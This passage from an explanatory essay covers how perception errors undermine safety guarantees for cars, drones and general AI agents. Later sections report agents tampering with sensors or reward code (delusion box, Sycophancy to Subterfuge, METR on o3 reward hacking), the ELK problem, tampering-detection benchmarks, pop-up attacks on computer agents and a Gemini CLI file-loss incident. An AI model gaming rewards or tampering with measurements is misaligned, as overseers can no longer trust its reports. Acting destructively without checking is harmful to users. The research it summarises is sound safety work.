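This limit is useful only while the car stays close to places it visited in training. How close it stays depends on the perception error, because the controller steers by the estimate. Suppose the controller can keep the car within 0.3 + 2e metres of the training path when the error is at most e. Combining the two limits gives a maximum distance of 0.83 metres from the path and a maximum error of 0.27 metres. If S were 0.5, each extra metre of distance could cause enough extra error to push the car another metre away, and neither the distance nor the error would have a limit. Dean and colleagues design the controller so that each round of this feedback is smaller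 than the last, which in this example means that 2 × S is less than 1.

Engineers have to estimate S by sampling states densely around each training point and taking the steepest change in error they find, plus a margin. With ten values per state variable, that takes 100 samples for two variables and a million for six. The argument also holds only if a given state always produces roughly the same image. Fog changes every image, even at positions the car visited in training, so the old value of S no longer applies.

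Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend the idea to nonlinear systems. A *control barrier function* h is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller may choose any action u that keeps h from falling too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h may fall quickly when the system is far from the edge but must stop falling when the system reaches it. For example, a car might have to stay at least 2 metres from a stationary object at distance d. If h = d − 2 and α(h) = 0.5h, the condition limits the car's speed towards the object to 0.5 × (d − 2) metres per second. At 22 metres the car may drive at up to 10 metres per second, and this limit falls steadily as it gets closer.

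The controller knows only the estimated state, so the 2020 method adds a margin for an error of up to ε:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ε · (K₁ + K₂ · |u|)

The constants K₁ and K₂ describe how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. The margin grows with the size of the action, because a strong action chosen for the wrong state can do more damage. In the example, K₂ is zero and the speed limit becomes 0.5 × (d − 2 − ε). With ε = 2 metres, a car that estimates its distance as 22 metres may drive at 9 metres per second and is safe if the true distance is at least 20 metres.

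Now suppose fog makes the estimate 8 metres too long. At a true distance of 14 metres, the car should drive at no more than 6 metres per second, but the condition still allows 9. If the error persists, the car is still moving at 3 metres per second when it reaches the 2-metre limit.

The theory also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state. On a street, a pedestrian hidden behind a van breaks this assumption, because the image is the same whether or not the pedestrian is there. The theory further assumes that some action satisfies the condition, but when the margin is large, there may be no such action. Dean and colleagues mention the usual remedy, which is to let the controller violate the condition at a high penalty. This keeps the software running, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold while the condition is violated.

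### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* specifies, for each true state, the outputs that the perception module may produce. If the car ahead is 20 metres away, the contract might allow estimates from 17 to 24 metres. The module's outputs must always fall within the contract, a condition called conformance, and the controller must keep the car safe whichever allowed output it receives.

Engineers can check a contract in simulation, where they know the true state. On the road, the car has only the output. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. For an output y, they compute the set of true states that could have produced it:

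M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }

Their software then picks the riskiest state in this set and gives the controller the values a perfect sensor would report in that state. If an estimate of 24 metres could come from any true distance between 20 and 27 metres, the controller acts as if the car ahead were 20 metres away.

One test used simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. One network detected the car ahead and another found the lane. Three steering controllers, three roads (a left curve, a right curve and a straight) and six kinds of weather made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the 45 with fog and rain it hit the car ahead or left its lane.

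The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73 percent) safe. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception, so slower driving alone does not explain the improvement. The results differ greatly between controllers.

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues checked the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state lay outside the set that the software had computed. They had used a Bayesian neural network to learn that set instead of deriving it from a proven contract. The network learned from about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states, recorded in three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather settings. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time, but the theorem requires 100 percent.

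All three controllers used the same networks and the same learned set. Seven of the 12 failures were on the left curve. The most likely reason for the difference between controllers is that they steered the car through different positions, some of which the three hours of driving covered poorly. If so, a contract learned with one controller may not hold for another, because changing the controller can shift the networks' inputs, just as a new driving policy can shift a detector's inputs.

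The proof also requires that an action which is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. Braking for a car ahead meets this condition, because braking hard enough for a car 20 metres away is also enough for one 27 metres away. Steering may not meet it, because if the set contains positions near both edges of the lane, steering away from one edge takes the car towards the other.

### Margins that adapt to conditions

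In the fog example, a fixed margin of 2 metres was too small for an error of 8. A fixed margin of 8 metres would slow the car needlessly on every clear day. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, make the margin depend on how unfamiliar the input looks. They start with a network that comes with a measure of epistemic uncertainty, Unc(y), and labelled data like the training data. For each example they divide the actual error by the uncertainty, and they keep the largest ratio φ. In use, the margin for an input y is

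ε(y) = φ · Unc(y)

If the worst ratio is 2 metres per unit of uncertainty, an input with an uncertainty of 1 gets a 2-metre margin, and one with an uncertainty of 4 gets an 8-metre margin. With several state variables, the method combines their separate ratios. The rest of the method is the barrier condition from 2020.

In the first test, a simulated model race car had to drive past an obstacle between it and its goal. The network had learned to estimate an obstacle's distance and direction from lidar scans of small circular obstacles, but the test obstacles were much larger squares, triangles and stars. Yun and Azizan compared an ordinary barrier function, which has no margin for error, with two versions of their method. One measures uncertainty by how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and measures how well the training data determined the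 weights that matter for the current input. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| Safety filter and obstacles | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, familiar circles | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, new shapes | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD, new shapes | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble, new shapes | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was slightly better at telling new shapes from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956, but the car that used it got stuck two times out of three. The ensemble's uncertainty rose so sharply for new shapes that the margins left the car no room to pass. So a monitor's detection score is a poor guide to how well a machine will drive with it.

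The theory doesn't fully explain why the SCOD version succeeded. Its margin contained the true distance only 21 percent of the time and the true direction 54 percent, so the assumption behind the guarantee was usually false. It worked because the margin was large enough to make the car steer away. The result also depends on how many calibration examples with unusual uncertainty scores the method discards before computing φ. When Yun and Azizan discarded almost none, φ for distance more than doubled and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1 to 28.3 percent.

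The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. Its controller was designed to steer it at the obstacle, and the safety filter had to prevent a crash. The ordinary filter collided in 97 of 100 runs in washed-out light that imitated dense fog, with a cube in place of the familiar sphere. Neither version of ATOM-CBF collided. But the robot had no goal to reach in this test, so the result doesn't show whether it could still have done anything useful. No collisions in 100 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3 percent.

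Other road users' behaviour can also shift. In dense traffic, for example, people may swerve more than they did in the recordings, which makes a car's predictions of their movements less accurate. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this form of shift, in which the car can still locate others accurately. The planner keeps the car out of a conformal region around each predicted position, but ordinary conformal regions are valid only if people behave as they did in the calibration data.

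Rahaman and colleagues assume that the car can measure some condition that the behaviour depends on, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model, trained on recordings from several conditions, produces artificial prediction errors for the condition that the car has just measured. The planner calibrates its regions on these and enlarges them further:

C_robust = C + Δ(r)

C is the ordinary conformal limit, and r is an upper limit on how much the artificial errors differ from the real ones.

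A simulated car drove through a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, in ten environments where the obstacles headed for increasingly different places. The measured condition was how fast the obstacles moved sideways. The generative model was trained on only five of the environments. Regions calibrated for a single environment led to frequent collisions when the car planned its path only once, and using artificial errors without the extra term Δ(r) still led to some. With the extra term, the regions met their 90 percent target in all ten environments and the car almost never collided. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even when the regions were wrong.

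Each planning step took about 42 milliseconds without the artificial data and up to half a second with it. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but their simulated car makes a decision every eighth of a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second. The researchers leave to future work the shift that occurs when people change their behaviour in response to the car.

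### Shields for a range of sensor models

A shield, which blocks unsafe actions, can use beliefs instead of margins in metres. Scarbro and Mangal build one that uses the range of beliefs their confidence intervals produce. For example, after one detection, the probability that a pedestrian is in the lane ranges from 0.15 to 0.64. The shield calculates each action's lowest probability of being safe over that range. Driving on is safe only if the lane is empty, so its lowest probability is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the shield requires at least 0.95, it blocks that action and the agent has to choose another.

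They tested several shields on small simulated problems, with 200 runs for each setting. In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows a runway's centreline, with error rates taken from a real vision network. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid of 49 cells but receives only three different observations. A run fails if the agent leaves the safe region, and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

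| Shield | TaxiNet, failed | TaxiNet, stuck | Obstacle, failed | Obstacle, stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief, single-number error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Range of beliefs, estimated by sampling | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| Range of beliefs, with a guarantee | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Allowing for a range of error rates reduces failures, but on Obstacle only 14 percent of runs with the guaranteed shield succeed, compared with 32 percent with the single-belief shield. On a third problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the observations nearly reveal the state, and every usable shield succeeds in 97 to 99 percent of runs. The extra caution helps only where observations are ambiguous, which is also where it is most likely to leave the agent with no allowed action.

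The guarantee is also weak over long periods. If every action is safe with probability at least β, and safe actions always keep the agent in the safe region, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least β^H. For β = 0.95 and the 20 steps of TaxiNet, this lower bound is 0.36, although 66 percent of the actual runs stayed safe. With the same β, a car that makes ten decisions a second would have a lower bound of 0.006 after ten seconds. Raising that to 99 percent would require a β of 0.9999.

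Computing the full range of beliefs exactly is impractical, because the number of extreme cases grows exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal instead enclose the range in a simpler shape and update it at each step by solving a set of optimisation problems. This takes 100 to 100,000 times as long as the simple shields, which need only microseconds. The method was practical for TaxiNet and Obstacle, which have 16 and 50 states, but not for problems with 82 and 344 states, which is still far fewer than a real street has.

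In all these tests, the simulated error rates were within the shield's intervals, even when an optimiser chose them to cause as many failures as possible. The results therefore don't show how the shield would perform in fog that its designers hadn't allowed for.

### Fallback plans, and when stopping is not safe

Another approach is to prepare for times when perception fails completely. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines a runtime monitor with a fallback plan that needs no camera. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. At each step it computes two plans with the same first action. The normal plan uses the perception module's estimate. The fallback plan uses only measurements that the designers trust, such as speed, and must end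 in a *recovery set*, a group of states where the machine can stay safe without its camera. If the monitor raises an alarm, the machine switches to the fallback plan it computed one step earlier.

The controller allows for perception errors up to a chosen limit, and the monitor's job is to raise an alarm when the error exceeds it. To set the alarm threshold, engineers record trial runs in the new conditions and take the monitor's score at the first moment in each run when the error is too large. Using only one moment per run avoids the problem that consecutive frames are not independent. If n of the trial runs contain such a fault, then

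P(missed fault) ≤ δ + 1 / (n + 1) + shift

The designers choose δ. The last term measures how much faults in use differ from those in the trials, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The guarantee holds even if the monitor's score is poor, but the machine then stops unnecessarily more often.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The vision network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and the simulator added rain, snow and darkness. When it started to rain, the network's estimates became so poor that, without a fallback, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and set the allowed risk at 10 percent. In 900 test runs with the fallback, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 percent of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended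 in failure.

A hundred runs are few compared with 40,000 training images, but a stricter risk limit requires more examples of failure. The trials must contain at least 10 faults for a total risk of 10 percent, and at least 1,000 for 0.1 percent. Collecting that many faults is easy in a simulator but much harder with a real aircraft. The method also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so the first patch of fog would end a taxi ride.

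Stopping worked here because a stationary aircraft on an otherwise empty runway is safe. Sinha and colleagues also simulated a drone that loses its vision, and its safe response depends on where it is. If the drone is about to land, it should climb, because it can't judge its height without its camera. If it is flying across a city, it should land, but not on a busy road. Their controller slows the drone down before the road and lets it cross only when it has a plan for reaching safe ground on the far side if the camera fails halfway. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing place only after the failure, had to land the drone on the road.

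Stopping on a motorway in fog can be dangerous. If visibility is 50 metres, a driver approaching at 100 km/h, who needs about 83 metres to stop, can't avoid a car that has stopped in the lane. A needless stop therefore carries a far larger loss than the 1 in the braking example. If the loss is 50, the car should stop only when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 50/1,050, or about 0.05, so the correct fog belief of 0.006 no longer justifies stopping. Slowing down may still be worthwhile, because a car at 73 km/h can stop within 50 metres with one second to react and firm braking.

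The recovery set for such a car might be the hard shoulder or the next exit. While its cameras still work, the car would have to make sure it could reach one of these if they failed. That means keeping a recent record of where the shoulder is free, and not entering a tunnel or a long bridge without a shoulder when fog is likely. Pulling over can also cause harm, as it did when a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Speed measurements alone would not have revealed her, so the trusted measurements have to include whatever the car needs to check that the fallback is safe.

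### When perception is worse than the limit

All these guarantees assume a limit on how wrong perception can be, and distribution shift breaks such limits. Yun and Azizan raise this objection to the 2020 barrier functions, noting that the true error on an unfamiliar input can far exceed the assumed one. They add that earlier tests of these error limits used simple models or constant offsets rather than the deep networks most likely to break them.

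Researchers answer this objection in different ways. Dean and colleagues (2019) keep the system close to its training data, which helps if the system's own movements cause the shift but not if the weather does. Miao and colleagues accept the objection and write that any contract learned from data would face the same problem. They plan to search for environments that cause failures instead of choosing bad weather by hand. Scarbro and Mangal claim to guard against changed error rates only as far as feasible. Rahaman and colleagues concede that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. They propose estimating it from a few recordings made in the new conditions, using data from the most similar known conditions, or letting engineers adjust the assumed limit on its size.

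ATOM-CBF, Yun and Azizan's own method, needs no error limit in advance, but they say its safety depends on an uncertainty measure that rises when the error does. The objection therefore applies to ATOM-CBF as well, because an ensemble whose networks share a shortcut can give low uncertainty when it is wrong, which makes the safety margin too small.

Sinha and colleagues have perhaps the best answer. Their method limits how often the monitor misses a fault, which engineers can measure in trial runs, but it does not limit the error after an alarm. Trrials in rain, however, do not show how the monitor will score smoke. The formula still includes a term for this kind of shift, which Sinha and colleagues say cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions.

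Every method has to assume some limit on how wrong perception can be. Without one, perception's output would carry no information, and the car could take only actions that are safe in every possible state. A parked car can stay parked, but a car at 100 km/h on a foggy motorway may have no such action, because braking hard is dangerous if a lorry is close behind and driving on is dangerous if someone is in the lane. Designers can still choose which assumption to rely on. A fallback plan that was ready before the fog needs only the assumption that a wheel sensor measures speed correctly in fog, which is much easier to test than the assumption that a neural network's error stays below 2 metres.

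## What if an agent's goals and safety limits depend on its own estimate of the world?

More general agents depend on perception as much as cars and drones do, and their goals depend on it too. If a robot has to keep away from people, its software can apply that rule only to the people it has detected. If designers reward an agent based on its sensor readings, the agent may get more reward by altering the readings than by doing the job.

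### Safety terms in LeCun's agent

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes the modular agent in enough detail to show where its safety limits get their input. When the agent plans, it goes through these steps:

1. The perception module turns the observation x into an estimated state, s₀ = Enc(x).
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, and so on.
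3. The world model predicts the state after each action, sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the scores add up to a total F = Σₜ C(sₜ).
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower F, carries out the first one, and the process starts again.

The cost has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

The intrinsic costs ICᵢ are hard-wired and cover things like damage to the robot and wasted energy. Meta AI's summary also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The terms TCⱼ belong to a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs.

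Every term in the agent's objective is a function of s, its estimate of the world. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a penalty of 1 for each second of travel and 200 for passing within two metres of a person. The direct route takes 10 seconds and passes close to a worker, while a detour takes 16. If the perception module detects the worker, the direct route has a penalty of 210 and the robot takes the detour. If the module misses the worker, the safety term still works as designed, but it adds no penalty to the direct route's 10, and the robot drives past the worker at close range.

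As with the car, it would help for the robot to hold a belief instead of a single estimate. If it assigns a probability p to the worker being there, the direct route has an expected cost of 10 + 200p, so the detour is better whenever p is above 0.03. LeCun wants the world model to represent several possible states, and expects common sense to let an agent dismiss interpretations of an ambiguous scene that are inconsistent with that model. That would remove some phantom objects, but an agent whose model was trained on few examples of people on motorways might dismiss a real person there.

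LeCun favours building limits this way mainly because specifying an objective is simpler than programming a whole behaviour, and because the agent can still satisfy the objective when conditions change in ways that would defeat a fixed routine. He also says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". This stops the agent's learning from changing its goals, which is an advantage over a system whose goals and skills share the same weights.

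The design leaves at least three gaps in this protection, though. First, a configurator module sets the weights uᵢ for each task, so a safety term that nobody can edit could still end up with a weight near zero. Second, in the agent's faster mode, a trained policy maps the estimated state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost, so the safety terms have an effect only if the policy has already learned to satisfy them. Third, the encoder that supplies the fixed cost formula with its input s can change. If s is a learned representation and retraining changes what its numbers represent, the same formula may measure something else.

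A fourth problem depends on how engineers train the system. LeCun points out that gradients of the cost can flow back through the other modules, including perception, for planning and learning. If training adjusted the encoder to lower the cost, the warehouse robot would learn not to detect workers, because undetected workers add nothing to the cost. Engineers can prevent this by training perception only on its own targets and stopping the cost gradient before it reaches the encoder.

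The best-known published criticism, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), is mostly about goals rather than perception. It accepts that the design might lead to AI that is controllable and kind, but only if someone first solves a hard problem in the intrinsic cost module. One of LeCun's suggested drives gives the agent a low cost when it perceives joy in people nearby. An agent with flawless perception could satisfy that drive in ways nobody intended, for instance by drugging them. Perception is a separate problem, and solving one would not solve the other. A hard-wired formula has to detect joy in a learned representation, and a poster of a smiling face may produce the same numbers as a happy person.

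A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes architectural changes that might meet the criticism. LeCun still sees this as an engineering problem. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that recent security incidents with AI agents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control such risks. Driverless cars give that view some support, since engineering has made their injury crashes much rarer than those of human drivers. But finding out which states the cars misjudge took many millions of miles on public roads.

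### A proof about a model of the world

Engineers could require a proof that an agent's actions are safe, instead of relying on cost functions inside the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components for this. A *world model* describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the agent meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Engineers don't need to understand how the agent works internally to use this approach.

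The guarantee is relative to the world model, whose formal definition includes the sensors. For a state s and an action a, the model m(s, a) gives a set of joint probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The agent's policy takes only past observations and actions as input, never s. So a proof about what will happen to people has to rely on the part of m that links states to observations, which is like the sensor model of a POMDP but allows a set of distributions instead of a single one.

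The pedestrian detector shows what happens when that link is wrong. Suppose the world model allows a hit rate between 0.91 and 0.98 and treats frames as independent, and the car drives on only after three frames without a detection. A verifier can then prove that the car will drive on towards a pedestrian at most 0.09³, or 0.07 percent, of the time. In fog, with a hit rate of 0.40, the figure is 0.60³, or 22 percent. The proof is still mathematically valid, but the hit rates it assumes don't hold in fog.

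Dalrymple and colleagues write that developers should assume distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. They concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, since the answer to a safety question usually depends on the initial conditions, which have to be inferred from observations. Their driving example includes runtime monitors that check whether the assumptions about the operating domain still hold, and a backup system whose guarantee needs weaker assumptions.

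Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this concession deserves far more than the footnote it gets, because collecting good data on initial conditions is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system. More broadly, Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols. For example, engineers verified properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered only bugs in the program, not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect verification would still leave the other 80 percent. Driverless cars still don't come with a guarantee that they won't crash, even though companies have strong reasons to want such proofs.

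Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. If a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, then a proof about the model also applies to the real system, even without complete data on the initial conditions. Ammann also describes shortening the proof by verifying only that, for the next two steps or so, the system stays in states from which a simple backup controller can recover.

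This approach handles uncertainty well when the designers know about it. A sound model of a street allows for a child behind the parked van, so the verifier would reject any plan that is safe only if nobody is there. But covering more conditions requires a wider model, which weakens the guarantee. To cover fog, the model would have to allow hit rates from 0.40 to 0.98, and the best guarantee for the three-frame rule would then be 22 percent, even in sunshine. To cover conditions nobody has measured, it would have to allow hit rates down to zero, and the guarantee would be worthless. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who made a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that anyone can build models for open-ended settings that are both sound and narrow enough to be useful.

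Hatfield-Dodds also objects that monitoring a system at runtime would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. But a monitor that watches for unfamiliar inputs will miss some of them, and its miss rate limits the overall assurance.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose sensors with their own proofs, which would reveal any failure or tampering. Such a camera could show that nobody had changed an image after the light reached the lens, but not that the figure in the image was a person rather than a poster. Ammann limits the claim to domains that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In a grid, many of the important quantities are voltages and currents that instruments measure directly, so estimating the state takes much less inference than it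 does on a street.

### When an agent gains by changing the report

Nothing in the system benefited from the errors described so far, such as the robot's failure to detect the worker. A different problem arises if the agent's reward depends on its sensor readings. The agent can then gain from a false reading, and a planner that is good at finding high rewards may find a way to produce one.

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied the pure form of this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a function d, which can rewrite the observation before it arrives:

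observation received = d(observation from the world)

If d leaves everything unchanged, the agent sees the world as it is. But the agent may choose a d that always returns the observation it most prefers.

They considered idealised agents that know how to find the best plan, and asked which of them would use the box. An agent that maximises a reward signal will, because the signal arrives as part of the observation and the box can set it to the maximum. If honest work earns 0.6 per step and the box earns 1, then over 100 steps the box yields 100 and the work 60. An agent with a goal also uses the box if its observations define the goal, and so does an agent that tries to make correct predictions, because a constant fake input is very easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has little reason to keep using the box, because a faked observation contains nothing it didn't already know.

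None of these agents is mistaken about the world. The reward-maximising agent uses the box because it correctly predicts what the box will do.

In principle, designers can avoid the problem by scoring states instead of observations. Suppose the warehouse robot considers covering its own camera. If its world model correctly predicts that the worker will still be there, the penalty for passing close by is still 200, so the robot gains nothing by covering the camera. LeCun's planner scores states in this way.

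The critic could bring the problem back, because it learns from a memory of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed, and those costs are based on the states the agent perceived. If the camera was once covered by accident while the robot drove among workers, the memory would contain no proximity costs for that period. A critic trained on that record could learn to predict low costs when the camera is covered, and the planner would then favor covering it. Whether this happens depends on how well the world model kept track of the workers while the camera was covered.

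### Finding out what a model knows

An overseer who suspects a false report could try asking the system. If the system planned a way to fool the overseer's cameras, some part of it probably represents what is really happening. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the difficulty of getting a system to report what it knows. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through cameras. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might have predicted this, while the people see nothing wrong.

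They suppose that engineers train a second component, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal state. People supply the correct answers for cases they understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The direct translator reads off what the AI has worked out about the diamond.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe, and gives that as the answer.

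They differ only where people are wrong, and for those cases there are no correct labels to train on. This resembles a shortcut in a pedestrian detector, except that more labels of the same kind can't help here, because the labellers share the error. Christiano and colleagues described how each of a series of training strategies could still produce the human simulator. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their failure to find one does not mean that ordinary training would usually go wrong.

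*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns part of this problem into a test. It defines *measurement tampering* as subverting several measurements at once so that they all indicate success when the task has failed. In its simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program that at first contains a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, a rock of equal hardness has replaced the diamond, and new code has faked the other two results.

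Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes aren't. The detector can use the measurements from both parts but never the true answers for the untrusted part. Its score is its AUROC for telling real successes from fake ones, where guessing would score 0.5. To estimate the highest achievable score, the researchers also trained a model on the true answers.

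| Dataset | Fact to establish | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Did an AI in a story earn its target profit? | Bank's website, call to the bank, transactions | Three methods beat them but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three signs in an edited version of the text | Some methods beat them but stayed below the ceiling |
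| Function correctness | Is a program right? | Test cases | No method came near the ceiling |

One of the better methods looks for failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal features to recognise such cases, then applies it to cases where all three measurements agree. If successful tampering leaves traces like those of failed tampering, the classifier can catch consistent fakes, which comparing the sensors can't. On the stories, some of the simple baselines scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake successes above real ones.

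These 2023 tests were small and artificial. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion weights, and the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, so nothing rewarded a model for hiding it.

Later experiments showed models tampering with their reward without being trained to do so. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials. This rate is low, but a model not trained on those tasks never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

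By 2025, AI models were exploiting the scoring in ordinary capability tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30 percent of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks. In a task that scored programs by their speed, it interfered with the timing and returned an answer that the scoring code had already computed. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was only 0.7 percent. METR thinks the rates differ mainly because the model could read the scoring code in the first set.

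METR also asked o3 afterwards whether the user had wanted this behaviour, and it answered no all ten times. So o3 is unlikely to have misunderstood the task.

### Why better perception is not enough

Improving the agent's perception makes unintentional errors rarer, but it doesn't change what the agent is rewarded for. It can also make tampering easier, because an agent with an accurate model of what each sensor can detect can use it to predict what the sensors will miss.

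Better measurements on the overseer's side help up to a point. Suppose that doing a task properly takes 10 units of effort and fooling one sensor takes 2. With three sensors, tampering takes 6 units and is easier than doing the task. With six sensors it takes 12, so honest work is easier. But if a more capable agent can fool each sensor with 1 unit, tampering with all six takes only 6. The extra sensors also help only if each has to be fooled separately, since one false signal that fools all of them makes their number irrelevant. This is the same problem as correlated sensor failures, except that here the agent is looking for the common cause.

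Designers can also reduce an agent's incentive and opportunity to manipulate its estimate by keeping the scoring code and sensors out of its reach, or by rewarding it for outcomes that people later check by other means. These measures don't make the estimate more accurate, so they don't help with ordinary perception errors. A developer therefore has to work out whether manipulation or ordinary error caused a failure before choosing a remedy.

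### Software agents that misread a screen

Agents that operate computers also have to estimate a state, including which files exist, which window is open and whether the last command worked. They observe it through screenshots and tool output, which are much cleaner than a camera image in fog, but the agents still misread them.

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) added pop-up windows to the screens of agents working in two standard test environments, OSWorld and VisualWebArena. A person would recognise such a window as irrelevant and close or ignore it. The agents clicked on the pop-ups in 86 percent of cases on average, and their rate of completed tasks fell by 47 percent. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups, or labelling the windows as advertisements, did not stop the attack. The pop-ups were designed to mislead, so these figures don't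 show how often agents misread ordinary screens. Newer models may also resist such pop-ups better.

Agents can also fail to use information they can plainly see. For *Just Do It!?* (2025), Shayegani, Hines and colleagues wrote 90 computer tasks in which the sensible course is to stop or reconsider, for example because the context makes the request harmful or the goal is impossible. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed what the researchers call blind goal-directedness in 80.8 percent of cases on average. Only part of that figure comes from wrong estimates of the state, because some failures come from poor priorities.

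An incident from July 2025 shows more clearly how a wrong estimate of the world can cause harm on its own. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On that system, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead, so each file overwrote the one before, and almost all of them were lost. The agent had no incentive to destroy anything, and its plan would have been correct if the folder had existed. One extra command, to list the directory before moving the first file, would have revealed the error.
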